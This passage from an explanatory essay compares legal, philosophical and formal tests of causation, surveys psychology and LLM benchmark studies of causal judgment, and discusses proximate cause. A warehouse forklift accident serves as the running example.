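The NESS test, which Wright developed from earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, is more exact. It counts an act as a cause if the act was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. The railway's fire, the wind and the dry timber were together enough to burn the property, even leaving out the other fire, but the wind and timber alone were not. The same reasoning applies to the other fire, so both are causes. Likewise, if three people push a car off a cliff and two would have been enough, each person's push is a cause.

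The test also deals with Jim's poisoning. A set that includes the poison is sufficient for death by poisoning only if Jim is still alive when the poison takes effect, and he was not. Critics object that this answer is circular, since nobody could know that the poison set was incomplete without already knowing how Jim died. The objection seems right but limited, because people can still use the test to organise what they know about how a harm came about and to correct the but-for test where it goes wrong.

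A more practical objection to the NESS test is that it counts very small contributions as causes. In *Warren v. Parkhurst* (1904), 26 mills each discharged what the court called a "merely nominal" amount of pollution into a creek, and together they ruined it. If 20 discharges would have been enough to ruin the creek, each mill belongs to some set of 20 in which its discharge was necessary. The New York court did not have the NESS test and found the mills liable by treating them as if they had acted together.

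The third edition of the Restatement drops "substantial factor". It keeps the but-for test as the general rule and adds a rule for multiple sufficient causes. Under the added rule, each of several acts counts as a cause if it would have been a but-for cause at the same time without the others. In version B, Lee's skipped check would have been a but-for cause if Dana had kept to the limit, and Dana's speed would have been one if the brakes had been sound, so both count as causes.

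This rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't explain the result. The official commentary also extends the rule to acts that were sufficient only in combination with others, which brings back the problem of the mills. A separate provision excuses people whose contribution was trivial, so the Restatement uses a limit on liability to settle part of a question about causation.

### The warehouse as a set of equations

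Computer scientists and philosophers write causal stories as structural equations, which state how each event depends on others and therefore what would happen if someone changed one of them. Let *L* be 1 if Lee skipped the check and 0 if not. Let *D* be 1 if Dana exceeded the limit, and *P* be 1 if Priya was outside the path. All three are 1 in both versions, and only the equation for the injury differs:

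Version A: injury = *L* and *D* and *P*

Version B: injury = (*L* or *D*) and *P*

Under the but-for test, an act is a cause if setting its variable to 0 prevents the injury. In version A, this is true of all three acts. In version B, it is true only of *P*, because if either *L* or *D* alone is set to 0, the other two variables stay at 1 and the injury still happens. Under the NESS test, all three acts are causes in version B. *L* and *P* form a sufficient set, as do *D* and *P*, and each variable is necessary to at least one of these sets.

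The most widely used formal definition comes from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, use the modified form that Halpern published in 2015. An act, or a combination of acts, is an actual cause of a harm if it meets three conditions:

1. The act and the harm both happened.
2. The harm would not have happened if the act had been different, while some chosen set of other variables (possibly none) stayed at the values they really had.
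3. No smaller part of the combination meets the first two conditions.

The second condition handles preemption. In the usual example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it before Billy's arrives. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so Suzy's throw is not a but-for cause. But Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is an actual cause. No similar choice of facts to hold fixed makes Billy's throw an actual cause.

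In version B, Lee's act does not qualify as a cause alone, even with facts held fixed. Dana really was speeding, and with *D* held at 1 the injury happens whatever Lee did. Dana's act does not qualify alone either, for the same reason. Changing *L* and *D* together prevents the injury, and changing only one does not, so the two acts are jointly a cause and each is part of it. Earlier forms of the definition also allowed other variables to take values they did not really have, subject to further conditions. One could then suppose that Dana had kept to the limit, in which case the injury happens only if Lee skips the check. Under those earlier forms, Lee's act and Dana's each count as a cause alone.

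| Test | Causes in version A | Causes in version B |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | Lee's, Dana's and Priya's acts | Priya's act only |
| NESS | Lee's, Dana's and Priya's acts | Lee's, Dana's and Priya's acts |
| Halpern-Pearl, modified | Each act alone | Priya's act alone; Lee's and Dana's jointly |
| Halpern-Pearl, earlier forms | Each act alone | Each act alone |

For practical purposes, the last three rows agree that Lee and Dana both contributed in version B. Du and Chen (2026) prove a more general result about the test used in *Audita*, their system for auditing accidents that involve robots and AI agents. The test combines the modified definition with a check that an act's effects reached the outcome. It matches the NESS analysis whenever the model is monotone, which roughly means that an extra contributing act can never prevent the harm. Version B meets that condition. Audita's reports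 list breach of duty separately from causation, so they can record a finding like the one in *Barnett*, that someone broke a rule but the breach made no difference to the outcome.

Including Omar takes one more equation. If Dana speeds only when told to hurry, then *D* = *O*, where *O* is 1 if Omar gave the instruction. His instruction is then a but-for cause in version A. In version B it is not, but under the modified definition it and Lee's skipped check are jointly a cause.

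The weakness of this approach is that its verdict depends on the equations. Suppose someone describes the bottle with only three variables, for Suzy's throw, Billy's throw and the shattering, and leaves out whose rock hit. The equation becomes "shattered = Suzy threw or Billy threw", which has the same form as the equation for the two fires, so Billy's throw becomes part of a cause. The definition provides no way to detect the missing fact. Philosophers and computer scientists also haven't agreed on a final definition. They have kept revising the Halpern-Pearl approach, and some recent versions build on NESS-style sufficient sets.

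### How well models apply the tests

*Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (Vervoort and Nikolaev, 2025) tested chatbots on neuron diagrams, puzzles that philosophers use to compare theories of causation. Each neuron in a diagram either fires or does not, and can trigger or block others. Vervoort and Nikolaev put 25 diagrams into words ("If C would occur at t1, D would occur at t2...") and asked the chatbots whether the last neuron fired and what caused it to fire or not.

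In tests by Vervoort and Nikolaev, ChatGPT named the right causes in one diagram when running GPT-3.5 and in 13 when running GPT-4, including a standard case of preemption. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking got 14 diagrams fully right, DeepSeek-R1 got 10 and o3-mini got 2. Vervoort and Nikolaev asked these three models for short answers naming only the earliest causes, which may have lowered o3-mini's score. They also set the answer key, partly from published intuitions and partly from their own judgment and a definition they devised for the purpose.

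GPT-4 made one of its mistakes on a diagram in which neuron F, if it fired, would block the final neuron, E. GPT-4 correctly worked out that F did not fire, but then reversed F's effect on E and concluded that E did not fire because F had not. A similar mistake about the warehouse would be easy to miss in a fluent paragraph.

*TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark since updated with newer models, separately tests two skills that such puzzles combine. It gives models the complete rules of a simple machine, such as a program that moves a code change forward only if the tests pass and a reviewer approves. In one task, models run the machine forward. In the other, they name the smallest set of inputs that was necessary for a particular output. DeepSeek R1 got 96% of the steps right when running the machine forward, but on steps where at least one input mattered, it named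 the necessary inputs correctly only 32% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83% and 33%. Badly formatted answers scored zero, so the models' true ability may be somewhat higher.

When models got a step wrong, they had usually listed too many causes. This accounted for over 94% of errors without extended reasoning and 75 to 84% with it. The equivalent error in version B would be to tell Dana that the accident needed both the speed and the worn brakes, which is the answer for version A.

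*Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on short stories closer to what a user might describe. In one, Janet, whose job is to oil a machine, forgets to do it. Kate from Human Resources notices but doesn't oil it either, and the machine breaks down. When simply asked whether a given event had caused the outcome, models agreed with the answer key on 55 to 65% of 1,093 stories. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 54%. Four people who tried 100 of the stories averaged 66%.

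These scores are a weaker measure of causal logic than they appear to be, because the reference answers come from majority votes in psychology experiments, where norms affect what people call a cause. A 51–49 split also counts the same as a unanimous vote. Zhang and colleagues got a more useful result by changing the method. They had the models first record whether each event was necessary or sufficient, whether it broke a norm and whether it was intended, and then applied a fixed set of rules to those entries. Agreement with the majority answers rose for every model, to between 65 and 72%. Telling models to think step by step produced no consistent gain.

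All of these tests used models that are now behind the leading ones, and newer models reason better. The closest recent evidence is *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models on 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 64.6%. The answers often read well but skipped causal steps or drifted from the premise. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, graded the answers, and half of the score measured only whether an answer's own text supported each of its causal links. Questions about the history of technology are also much more open-ended than a question about brakes.

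The model can write down the variables and equations, and an ordinary program can then apply each test exactly, so a developer does not need to rely on the model to do the logic. Woydt and colleagues have built a program that finds every actual cause in networks of up to 15 variables, and the warehouse case needs about five. The user could also check the equations, which is easier than checking a paragraph of argument. But the program assumes the equations are correct, so someone still has to find out whether the right one uses "and" or "or".

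### Evidence for what did not happen

Reasoning alone can't settle whether Dana's speed made a difference, because the answer depends on what would have happened at the speed limit. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) notes that such counterfactual outcomes are unobservable by definition. The evidence has to come from tests, records and general knowledge of how forklifts and people behave.

For the forklift, the relevant physics is simple:

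stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*),

where *v* is the speed, *t* the driver's reaction time and *a* the rate at which the brakes slow the vehicle. Suppose that the limit is 2 metres per second, Dana was doing 4 and took one second to react. Suppose also that sound brakes slow the forklift by 2 metres per second every second, and the worn ones by only 0.5. The stopping distances are then:

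| Speed | Sound brakes | Worn brakes |
|---|---|---|
| At the limit | 3 m | 6 m |
| At Dana's speed | 8 m | 20 m |

If Priya stepped out 10 metres ahead, either sound brakes or a lawful speed would have saved her, as in version A. If she stepped out 5 metres ahead, only both together would have saved her, as in version B. At 7 metres, a lawful speed would have saved her but sound brakes would not, so Dana's speed is a but-for cause and Lee's skipped check is not. The answer depends on a few metres of distance and on the braking rate.

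The figures also show why Robertson's first step, identifying the injury, matters. At 5 metres with worn brakes, a forklift travelling at the limit would still have hit Priya, but at about 1 metre per second instead of nearly 4. Version B assumes that her ankle would have broken either way. If a doctor thought the slower impact would only have bruised it, Dana's speed would be a but-for cause of the fracture, though not of the collision.

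A chatbot can do this arithmetic, but without measurements it has to assume a braking rate, and it should say so. Its answer should then be conditional. If sound brakes would have stopped the forklift at that speed, the missed check made a difference. If not, the missed check may have been one of two sufficient causes.

Counterfactuals about people are harder to test than those about brakes. Whether Omar's instruction made a difference depends on how fast Dana would have driven without it. Dana's own answer is useful, but Dana has an obvious stake in it. If the forklift records its speed, the logs from days when nobody told Dana to hurry would be better evidence.

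## Picking out the main cause

Version A of the warehouse accident has at least three but-for causes, and Omar's instruction may be a fourth. A complete list would also include the weight of the forklift and the delivery that brought Priya to the site. But when people are asked what caused the accident, they usually name only one or two things, and whoever did those things tends to get the blame.

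Which causes people name depends partly on why they want to know. *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992) takes three purposes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. Someone who wants an explanation needs a "lantern", a cause that shows why the harm happened this time. Someone who wants to control what happens needs a "handle", a cause they can change. People may also name a cause to put a "stain" on the person who behaved badly. If Priya's solicitor wants a stain and names Dana's speed, while a safety engineer wants a handle and names the brake checks, neither has made a mistake.

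Even people who only want an explanation can disagree about the main cause. In an example Alicke takes from Hart and Honoré, a woman says that parsnips gave her husband indigestion, and his doctor says it was his stomach ulcer. She is comparing that evening with evenings when he ate something else, while the doctor is comparing him with people who have healthy stomachs.

### How broken rules affect the choice

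Psychologists and philosophers study this choice with vignettes, short written stories in which they change one detail at a time. They usually change a norm, which is a standard of what is common (a statistical norm) or of what ought to be done (a prescriptive norm).

In the best-known vignette, which Joshua Knobe and Benjamin Fraser published in 2008, a receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups take them. One day an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later that day the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left. Participants agreed much more strongly that the professor had caused the problem than that the assistant had.

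Schwenkler and Sievers, in *Cause, ‘Cause’, and Norm*, varied whether the professor had permission to take pens. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement that he had caused the problem averaged 3.70 when he had permission and 5.32 when he did not. They excluded 55 of their 126 participants for failing a comprehension check, but other researchers have found the same effect with this story.

Breaking a rule is often unusual as well as wrong, so either feature could explain why people pick it out as the cause. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes a 2009 experiment by Roxborough and Cumby that separated the two. Participants read a story in which the assistants never took pens and the professors always did, but only the assistants had permission. They still tended to say that the professor, not the assistant, had caused the problem.

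Alicke kept the broken rule the same and changed only the reason for breaking it. He had 174 students read about John, who hit another car at an intersection while driving at about 40 mph in a 30 mph zone. In one version John was hurrying home to hide an anniversary present from his parents, and in the other to hide a vial of cocaine. Each story also contained one other possible cause: oil on the road, a branch covering a stop sign, or another driver who ignored a stop sign. The students then completed the sentence "The primary cause of this accident was".

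The cocaine had no effect on the car's stopping distance, but 69 of the 87 students who read about it named John as the main cause, compared with 43 of the 87 who read about the present. Even when the other driver had gone straight through a stop sign, 17 of 29 students named John in the cocaine version, compared with 8 of 29 in the version with the present.

The gap was much smaller when Alicke asked people to rate how far John was a cause, from 0 to 10. The averages were 5.70 for the present and 6.50 for the cocaine. Asking for a single primary cause seems to make a modest difference in opinion produce a large difference in answers. A user who asks a chatbot "So whose fault was it?" is also asking for a single answer.

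When one person breaks a rule, it can also change how people see someone else who followed the rules. *Causal superseding* (Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) begins with *Carter v. Towne*, an 1870 case in which a man sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could reach it, and the child found it and got hurt. The court decided the seller was not the cause of the injuries, because the mother and aunt had been negligent.

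To test the idea, Kominsky and colleagues wrote a story about an office with a motion detector that goes off when two people come in at the same time. The boss tells Suzy to come at 9 am, and tells Billy either to come then too or to stay away. Both arrive at 9 and set off the detector. Agreement that Suzy caused this averaged 4.11 when Billy was supposed to be there and 2.46 when he was not, although Suzy did the same thing in both versions. The effect disappeared when one person was enough to trigger the detector, with average ratings for Suzy of 4.62 and 4.53.

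People don't generally treat causes as shares of a fixed total, so it is a poor explanation here to say that more causation for Billy leaves less for Suzy. Kominsky and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which participants judged each of several necessary causes to be fully responsible.

### A formula for causal strength

Icard and colleagues tried to capture all these results in one formula. They assume that people judge a cause by imagining alternatives, and that normal events come to mind more easily than abnormal ones.

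In the example of the detector that needs two people, someone assessing Billy's part imagines the morning many times. On the imagined mornings when Billy stays away, the person tests whether his arrival was necessary by checking whether his absence would have kept the detector silent, given that Suzy really was there. On the mornings when he arrives, the person tests whether his arrival would have been sufficient, leaving open whether Suzy comes. The strength of Billy's arrival as a cause is the share of all the imagined mornings on which it passes the test applied that morning.

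Let *b* be the probability of imagining Billy's arrival and *s* the probability of imagining Suzy's. Then, when the detector needs both:

strength of Billy's arrival = (1 − *b*) + *b* × *s*

The first term covers the mornings without Billy, when the detector never goes off. The second covers the mornings with him, when it goes off only if Suzy comes too. Suppose *b* is 0.1, because the boss told Billy to stay away, and *s* is 0.9. Billy's arrival scores 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and Suzy's scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. If the boss had told them both to come, with *b* and *s* both at 0.9, each would have scored 0.1 + 0.81 = 0.91. Forbidding Billy to come raises his score slightly, from 0.91 to 0.99, and cuts Suzy's from 0.91 to 0.19.

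When one person is enough to set off the detector, the mornings without Billy add nothing to the strength of his arrival as a cause, because Suzy would have set it off anyway. The mornings with Billy all count, so the strength of his arrival is *b*, or 0.1. The strength of Suzy's is 0.9, so Billy, who broke the rule, now ranks below her.

Icard and colleagues knew of no earlier prediction of this reversal, so they tested it. They used four stories, including the motion detector, and 426 participants rated Billy. A second experiment, with 370 participants, replaced forbidden acts with unlikely events. Kominsky and colleagues had run a similar comparison with a game won through a coin flip and a dice roll. They made the required roll either very easy or very hard and asked about the coin. The table gives the average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7, first for the normal version and then for the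 abnormal one. The Suzy and coin results come from Kominsky and colleagues, and the others from Icard and colleagues.

| Who or what participants rated | What changed | Both causes needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy | Billy broke a rule | 4.11 → 2.46 | 4.62 → 4.53 |
| The coin flip | The dice roll was unlikely | 5.19 → 2.88 | 4.27 → 4.46 |
| Billy | Billy broke a rule | 3.37 → 5.61 | 4.18 → 3.25 |
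| An event | The event itself was unlikely | 4.58 → 5.58 | 4.67 → 3.89 |

All the changes go in the direction the formula predicts, and the two small differences for Suzy and the coin in the last column are not statistically significant. The sizes fit less well. For any values of *b* and *s*, the formula predicts that Billy's rating falls at least as much when either person is enough as it rises when the detector needs both. In the experiment, it rose by 2.24 points and fell by only 0.93. Icard and colleagues claim only that the formula gets the directions right, and they didn't test whether people imagine many alternatives in this way.

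Another gap is that *b* and *s* mix how common an act is with how acceptable it is, so they are not ordinary probabilities. Icard and colleagues leave open how people combine the two, so anyone applying the formula to the warehouse would have to choose the numbers. Suppose mechanics at the site often skip checks but drivers rarely speed, say 0.6 for Lee and 0.1 for Dana, and take Priya's route as given. In version A, Dana's speed scores 0.96 and Lee's skipped check 0.46. In version B, Dana's speed scores 0.1 and Lee's skipped check 0.6. The main cause changes from Dana to Lee, although neither did anything differently. These scores are a guess, because the experiments varied only one person's conduct at a time, whereas both Lee and Dana broke a rule.

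### Rival explanations

The formula is one version of the broader explanation that broken norms make certain counterfactuals more salient. When the professor takes a forbidden pen, people readily imagine him leaving it on the desk, in which case the receptionist would have had something to write with. This explanation doesn't require anyone to be at fault, so it can also account for why the coin and the dice produced the same pattern as Suzy and Billy.

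Alicke argues that blame distorts causal judgment. When people see that someone has behaved badly, they want to hold him responsible, so they exaggerate his causal role to justify it. This explains well why the cocaine made John seem more of a cause. He broke the same speed limit in both versions, so the obvious alternative, driving at 30 mph, was also the same. The drug errand may also make it easier to imagine John not hurrying home at all, but blame is the more direct explanation.

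Another of Alicke's experiments is less decisive. He told 290 students about Robert, who missed a concert after four mishaps that each delayed him equally. Only one of them, such as being stopped for speeding, was Robert's fault. To measure causation, Alicke asked the students how the events could have gone differently, and they mentioned that mishap most often. Because he asked about alternatives to what happened, the result fits the counterfactual explanation just as well.

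Blame does not easily explain two of the other findings. In one experiment by Kominsky and colleagues, Billy and Suzy logged in to a computer at the same time, which happened to delete emails containing dangerous viruses. Suzy's causal rating still fell from 4.27 to 2.90 when Billy was not supposed to log in. Deleting viruses is a good result, so participants had no reason to clear Suzy of blame. The reversal in the "either is enough" stories is even harder to explain, because a wish to blame Billy should never make him seem less of a cause.

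Both processes may be at work, as Icard and colleagues allow. If blame raises a rule-breaker's rating whatever the causal structure, it would make the rise in Billy's rating larger and the fall smaller, which is how the ratings differ from the formula. The mismatch was much smaller for events that were merely unlikely (a rise of 1.00 and a fall of 0.78), which also fits this explanation, though the stories were different.

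The remaining explanations are about the word "cause". Samland and Waldmann (2016) suggest that participants hear a question about accountability. Someone with a purely factual idea of causation may still take "Did the professor cause the problem?" to mean "Does the professor have to answer for it?" Schwenkler and Sievers found some support for this kind of view by also asking whether the professor "took a pen". Agreement was 5.97 when he had permission and 5.82 when he did not, which was not a significant difference.

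Taking a pen is a causal act, but this comparison isn't quite fair. The professor takes his pen whatever the assistant does, whereas the receptionist's problem depends on them both, so the counterfactual explanation might also account for the result. Schwenkler and Sievers ran further experiments to address this and report that, across several verbs, the norm effect appeared mainly where the verb had a negative tone.

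Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012), in *Two types of typicality*, go further and argue that "cause" is a partly normative concept when people apply it to a person, closer in meaning to "is responsible for". They distinguish what is typical of a group from what is typical of one person, because the two should affect causal judgments differently if this is right. A group's habits should make no difference, since "everybody does it" is a poor excuse. A person's own bad habits should make that person seem more of a cause, since someone who jaywalks every day is more likely to bring about an accident eventually.

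The two views disagree about a case in which Dana speeds on every shift. According to the formula, the habit makes the speeding more normal and so, in version A, less of a cause, whereas Sytsma and colleagues think it makes the speeding more of a cause. They tested their predictions on the pen story and report that the results supported their view. The coin and the dice aren't evidence against that view, because it is only about people.

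None of the four explanations covers everything. The reversal is the best evidence for salient counterfactuals, the cocaine case is the best evidence for blame, and the findings on verbs and habits best support the two views about meaning. Some of the experiments may also have a simpler flaw, because researchers often neglect what the people in the story know, as Kirfel and Lagnado point out in *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*. A driver who ignores a warning about the brakes differs from one who never received it, and if the story doesn't say which happened, readers may make their own assumption.

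### Counting the same wrong twice

Blame normally depends on causation, as it does in the attribution theory that Yu and colleagues use. The experiments suggest that blame, or at least the broken rule, also influences the causal judgment, which makes the reasoning circular.

An answer about version A might go like this: Dana broke the speed limit, so the speed was the main cause, and Dana therefore deserves most of the blame. This counts the violation twice. Breaking the speed limit is a good reason to blame Dana, but it is also the reason the answer gives for calling the speed the main cause, so the causal claim only looks like separate evidence. In the stories that Icard and colleagues used, breaking a rule added more than two points to Billy's causal rating without changing what he physically did, so anyone who cites that higher rating as a reason to blame him is counting the broken rule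 again.

A language model could easily fall into this circular reasoning, because once it has written "the main cause was Dana's speed", that statement can influence its later judgment about blame.

Norms have a legitimate role in the causal step. The but-for test compares what happened with what would have happened if the site limit had been followed, and Lee's failure to inspect the brakes is on the list because he had a duty to inspect them. Neither use of norms makes one cause stronger than another.

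One way to detect the circle is to change a fact that affects blame but not the physical events. Dana might have been hurrying to help an injured colleague, or to get out for a cigarette. If the forklift, the speed and the distances are the same in both versions, the speed contributed equally to the accident. If an AI system names the speed as the "main cause" only in the cigarette version, its judgment about blame has influenced its causal finding.

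### Should a model choose causes as people do?

There is a reasonable case for models picking out the main cause the way people do. A model that gave oxygen and a dropped match equal weight would be unhelpful to a user who asks what caused a fire. The cause people usually choose also tends to be a practical one to act on. Hitchcock and Knobe, in a passage that Schwenkler and Sievers quote, argue that the concept of causation helps people pick out suitable "targets of intervention". If the receptionist wants pens on her desk next week, the obvious step is to stop the professors from taking them.

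The case is stronger still if Sytsma and colleagues are right that "cause" partly means "is responsible for". A model that ignored norms would then be misusing an ordinary English word, and its users would misunderstand it. Knobe describes an opposing view, on which people judging causes are attempting something like a scientific investigation but aren't very good at it. If so, the norm effect is an error, and a model has no more reason to copy it than to copy mistakes in arithmetic.

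The argument against copying the pattern is that it can lead to bad decisions in particular disputes. Suppose Dana turns out to have been drinking in version A. The brakes are just as worn, and a proper check would still have prevented the accident. Going by the results for Suzy, people would now see Lee's skipped check as less of a cause. A manager who accepted that judgment might fire Dana and leave the brake checks unchanged.

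Version B is worse. A model that copied the reversal would treat Dana's speed as less of a cause because speeding was against the rules. That might accurately imitate how people answer, but probably no one would defend it as advice.

Copying also raises the question of whose norms the model should use. Icard and colleagues cite a 2008 study of abortion and euthanasia in which people with opposite moral views reached opposite causal judgments about the same acts. In a private dispute, the norms usually come from the user. Dana writes that Priya was outside the walkway and plays down the speed, so a model that gave extra causal weight to broken rules would give that weight to the rule Dana chose to mention.

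On balance, a model should understand how people ordinarily use "cause" but not base its findings on that usage. It can take "What caused this?" as a request for the few causes that matter to the user, and leave out background conditions such as oxygen. But it should first establish which acts contributed, using tests that ignore motive, and then explain why it is singling one out. For example, it could tell Dana, "The speed, the brakes and the courier's route all contributed, and the speed is the part you controlled." Dana can then see why the model picked the speed, which would be unclear from "The speed was the main cause" alone.

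If Schwenkler and Sievers are right that more specific verbs carry less judgment, using them helps too. "The forklift took 20 metres to stop" is harder to mistake for an accusation than "Dana caused the accident".

### How models choose causes

*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to compare models with people on this step. It used 144 causal stories from 20 papers, and 25 people answered yes or no to each. In one story, a merry-go-round horse can hold only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy climbs on, although he is not allowed to, and the horse breaks. People tend to say that Billy caused it to break.

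Nie and colleagues sorted the stories into "yes", "no" and "ambiguous", using "ambiguous" when opinion was close to evenly split. Of the models tested, GPT-4 agreed with people most often, on 43.1% of the stories. Answering "no" every time would have scored about 35%. Misreading doesn't seem to explain GPT-4's disagreements. In a sample of 10 causal stories where it had differed from people, it restated the facts correctly every time.

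They then measured how much each feature of a story changed the answers. People were about 25 percentage points more likely to call an event a cause when it was abnormal. This effect was even larger in the OpenAI model text-davinci-003 and absent in several small models. People also gave more weight to prescriptive norms than to statistical ones, as did GPT-4 and an early Claude model. Text-davinci-003 and the ChatGPT of the time gave more weight to statistical norms. In the warehouse example, those two models might have given more weight to whether speeding was rare at the site than to whether it was against the rules.

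These are averages over all the stories that share a feature, so they can hide differences between those stories. For example, breaking a rule makes an act seem more of a cause when the harm needs both acts, but less of one when either act is enough. A model could match the human average and still miss this reversal. All the models in this test are also long out of date.

The later benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, HCR-Bench, grew out of a set of 187 questions in Big-Bench Hard, an older collection of difficult tasks for language models. They kept 133 of the stories, wrote 30 new questions about them and had GPT-4o rewrite the results in new settings, which brought the total to 1,093. To decide whether an event caused the outcome, their method, HCR-Reasoner, applies these rules to the form that the model has filled in for each event:

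1. If the event was both necessary and sufficient, the answer is yes.
2. If it was sufficient but not necessary, other events could have produced the outcome too. The earliest of these counts as the cause. If they happened at the same time, the model compares how responsible each one was, given any broken norms and intentions, and the most responsible counts. Ties all count.
3. If it was an actual cause but not sufficient alone, the answer is yes if it broke a norm or someone did it intentionally. Otherwise, the answer is yes only if its place in the order of events makes it the most responsible.
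4. If it was neither sufficient nor an actual cause, the answer is no.

(The printed pseudocode picks the latest event in the second rule, but the explanation beside it says the earliest.)

This procedure raised GPT-4's agreement with the majority answers from 63.8% to 71.8%. For DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, agreement rose from 57.1% to 69.7%. Nearly all of the gain came from the rules. When the models filled in the form but then answered for themselves, GPT-4 scored 64.3% and DeepSeek-R1 58.9%. By comparison, GPT-4 scored 62.5% when simply told to think step by step and 66.5% when given worked examples.

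But the benchmark favours the method, because Zhang and colleagues checked each rewritten story by running these same rules on its correct form, and every story passed. A model that filled in the form perfectly should therefore get all the rewritten stories right, whether or not the rules describe how people judge causes in general. The original 187 questions, which also include some about intention, are a fairer test, and GPT-4 improved on them from 66.8% to 75.5%.

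That is above the human average of 69.6% on the same questions, though the best person scored 100%. It doesn't mean GPT-4 judges causes better than people do, because the answer key follows the majority even where opinion was almost evenly split. A person can reason carefully and still score badly. A model that beats the average is good at predicting the majority, which is a different skill from working out what made a difference to the outcome.

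The warehouse example shows problems with the rules themselves. In version A, the skipped check, Dana's speed and Priya's route were all necessary, none was sufficient alone, and all three broke a site rule. Under the third rule, the answer is therefore "yes" for each of them, which is defensible but doesn't pick out a main cause.

In version B, if the model treats Priya's position as background, the skipped check and the speed are each sufficient for the accident and neither is necessary. Under the second rule, only the earlier one counts as a cause, so Lee's skipped check is a cause and Dana's speed is not. Zhang and colleagues designed that rule for cases of preemption, such as Suzy's rock. Lee's skipped check came first, but it did not stop the speed from having its effect, because the worn brakes and the speed were both affecting the forklift when it hit Priya. If the model lists Priya's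 position as a separate event, neither act is sufficient alone and a different rule applies.

The newest models that Zhang and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, date from early 2025, so current models would probably make fewer mistakes on the form. But a better model would still get the wrong answer about Dana in version B, because that mistake comes from the rule about timing.

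## Deciding how far legal responsibility extends

Suppose Priya goes to hospital after the accident. A doctor carelessly overlooks part of the fracture on the X-ray, the ankle heals badly, and Priya is left with a permanent limp. In version A, she would not have needed a doctor if Dana had kept to the limit or Lee had checked the brakes, so both failures are but-for causes of the limp as well as the fracture. That doesn't settle whether anyone at the warehouse has to pay for the limp.

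Factual causation can't settle how far legal responsibility extends because it has no natural stopping point. As Knobe and Shapiro (2021) point out in *Proximate Cause Explained*, even the doctor who delivered a future poisoner is a factual cause of the poisoning. Courts therefore apply a second limit, called proximate cause or scope of liability. It determines which of the harms that a wrongful act helped cause are the wrongdoer's legal responsibility. It has no agreed definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lawyers often treat "direct", "foreseeable" and "not coincidental" as synonyms, but court decisions show that they differ in meaning.

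### Directness and foreseeability

Under the directness test, a wrongdoer is liable for whatever follows directly from the wrong, however surprising. In the English case *Re Polemis* (1921), workers dropped a plank into a ship's hold, causing a spark that ignited petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. Nobody could have expected a falling plank to start a fire, but the court held the workers' employers liable because the fire was a direct result.

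The test is harder to apply when other people act between the original act and the harm. In *Henningsen v. Markowitz* (1928), a New York shopkeeper illegally sold an air rifle to a 13-year-old. The boy's mother hid it, he found it six months later, and a shot during target practice blinded a younger child in one eye. The court asked whether the shopkeeper's "active force" had "come to rest in a position of apparent safety", decided that it had not, and held him liable. Joseph Beale, the scholar who devised this wording, had reached the opposite result in a very similar example. Priya's case is just as unclear, because Dana's "force" might have come to rest when Priya reached the hospital or might have stayed active until her ankle healed.

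Many courts ask instead whether the harm was foreseeable. Owen (2009) illustrates this question with the standard American example, *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). Railway staff clumsily helped a man onto a moving train and dislodged his package. It contained fireworks, which exploded and toppled scales onto a passenger many feet away. She lost her case because the staff could not have foreseen any danger to her. The majority treated this as a question of whether the railway owed her a duty of care, while Judge William Andrews, dissenting, treated it as one of proximate cause.

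*The Wagon Mound* (1961) replaced the directness test in much of the Commonwealth. Oil from a ship spread across Sydney Harbour, molten metal from a wharf ignited cotton floating in the oil, and the wharf burned. The Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, rejected *Re Polemis* and held that a wrongdoer is liable only for foreseeable kinds of damage. It found, on the evidence presented, that a fire was not foreseeable. Five years later, the owners of two other ships damaged in the same fire won their case with better evidence that it was foreseeable.

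The result also depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. Dana could foresee that an injured pedestrian might receive poor treatment, but not that a doctor would overlook part of a fracture. Courts usually require only that the general kind of harm be foreseeable. Knobe and Shapiro quote the American treatise *Prosser and Keeton on the Law of Torts*, which acknowledges that in some cases "foreseeable" has "traveled a long way from its original meaning".

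### Harm within the risk, and fragile victims

Section 29 of the third Restatement offers a more definite procedure. It limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. A court first lists the dangers that made the conduct careless, then checks whether the harm came from one of them.

Open Casebook gives the example of a speeding driver whose car is hit by a falling boulder, which injures a passenger. The boulder would have missed if the car had been going at a different speed, so the speeding is a but-for cause. But falling boulders aren't the reason speeding is dangerous, so the driver would probably not be liable.

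Dana's site has a speed limit because fast forklifts injure people, so the fracture is clearly within the risk. Injured people need treatment, and treatment sometimes goes wrong, so the limp probably is too. If a light fitting had fallen on Priya in the waiting room, that injury would probably be outside the risk. She would not have been there without the accident, but speeding forklifts don't make light fittings more likely to fall. People using this procedure can still disagree about how broadly to describe the risk.

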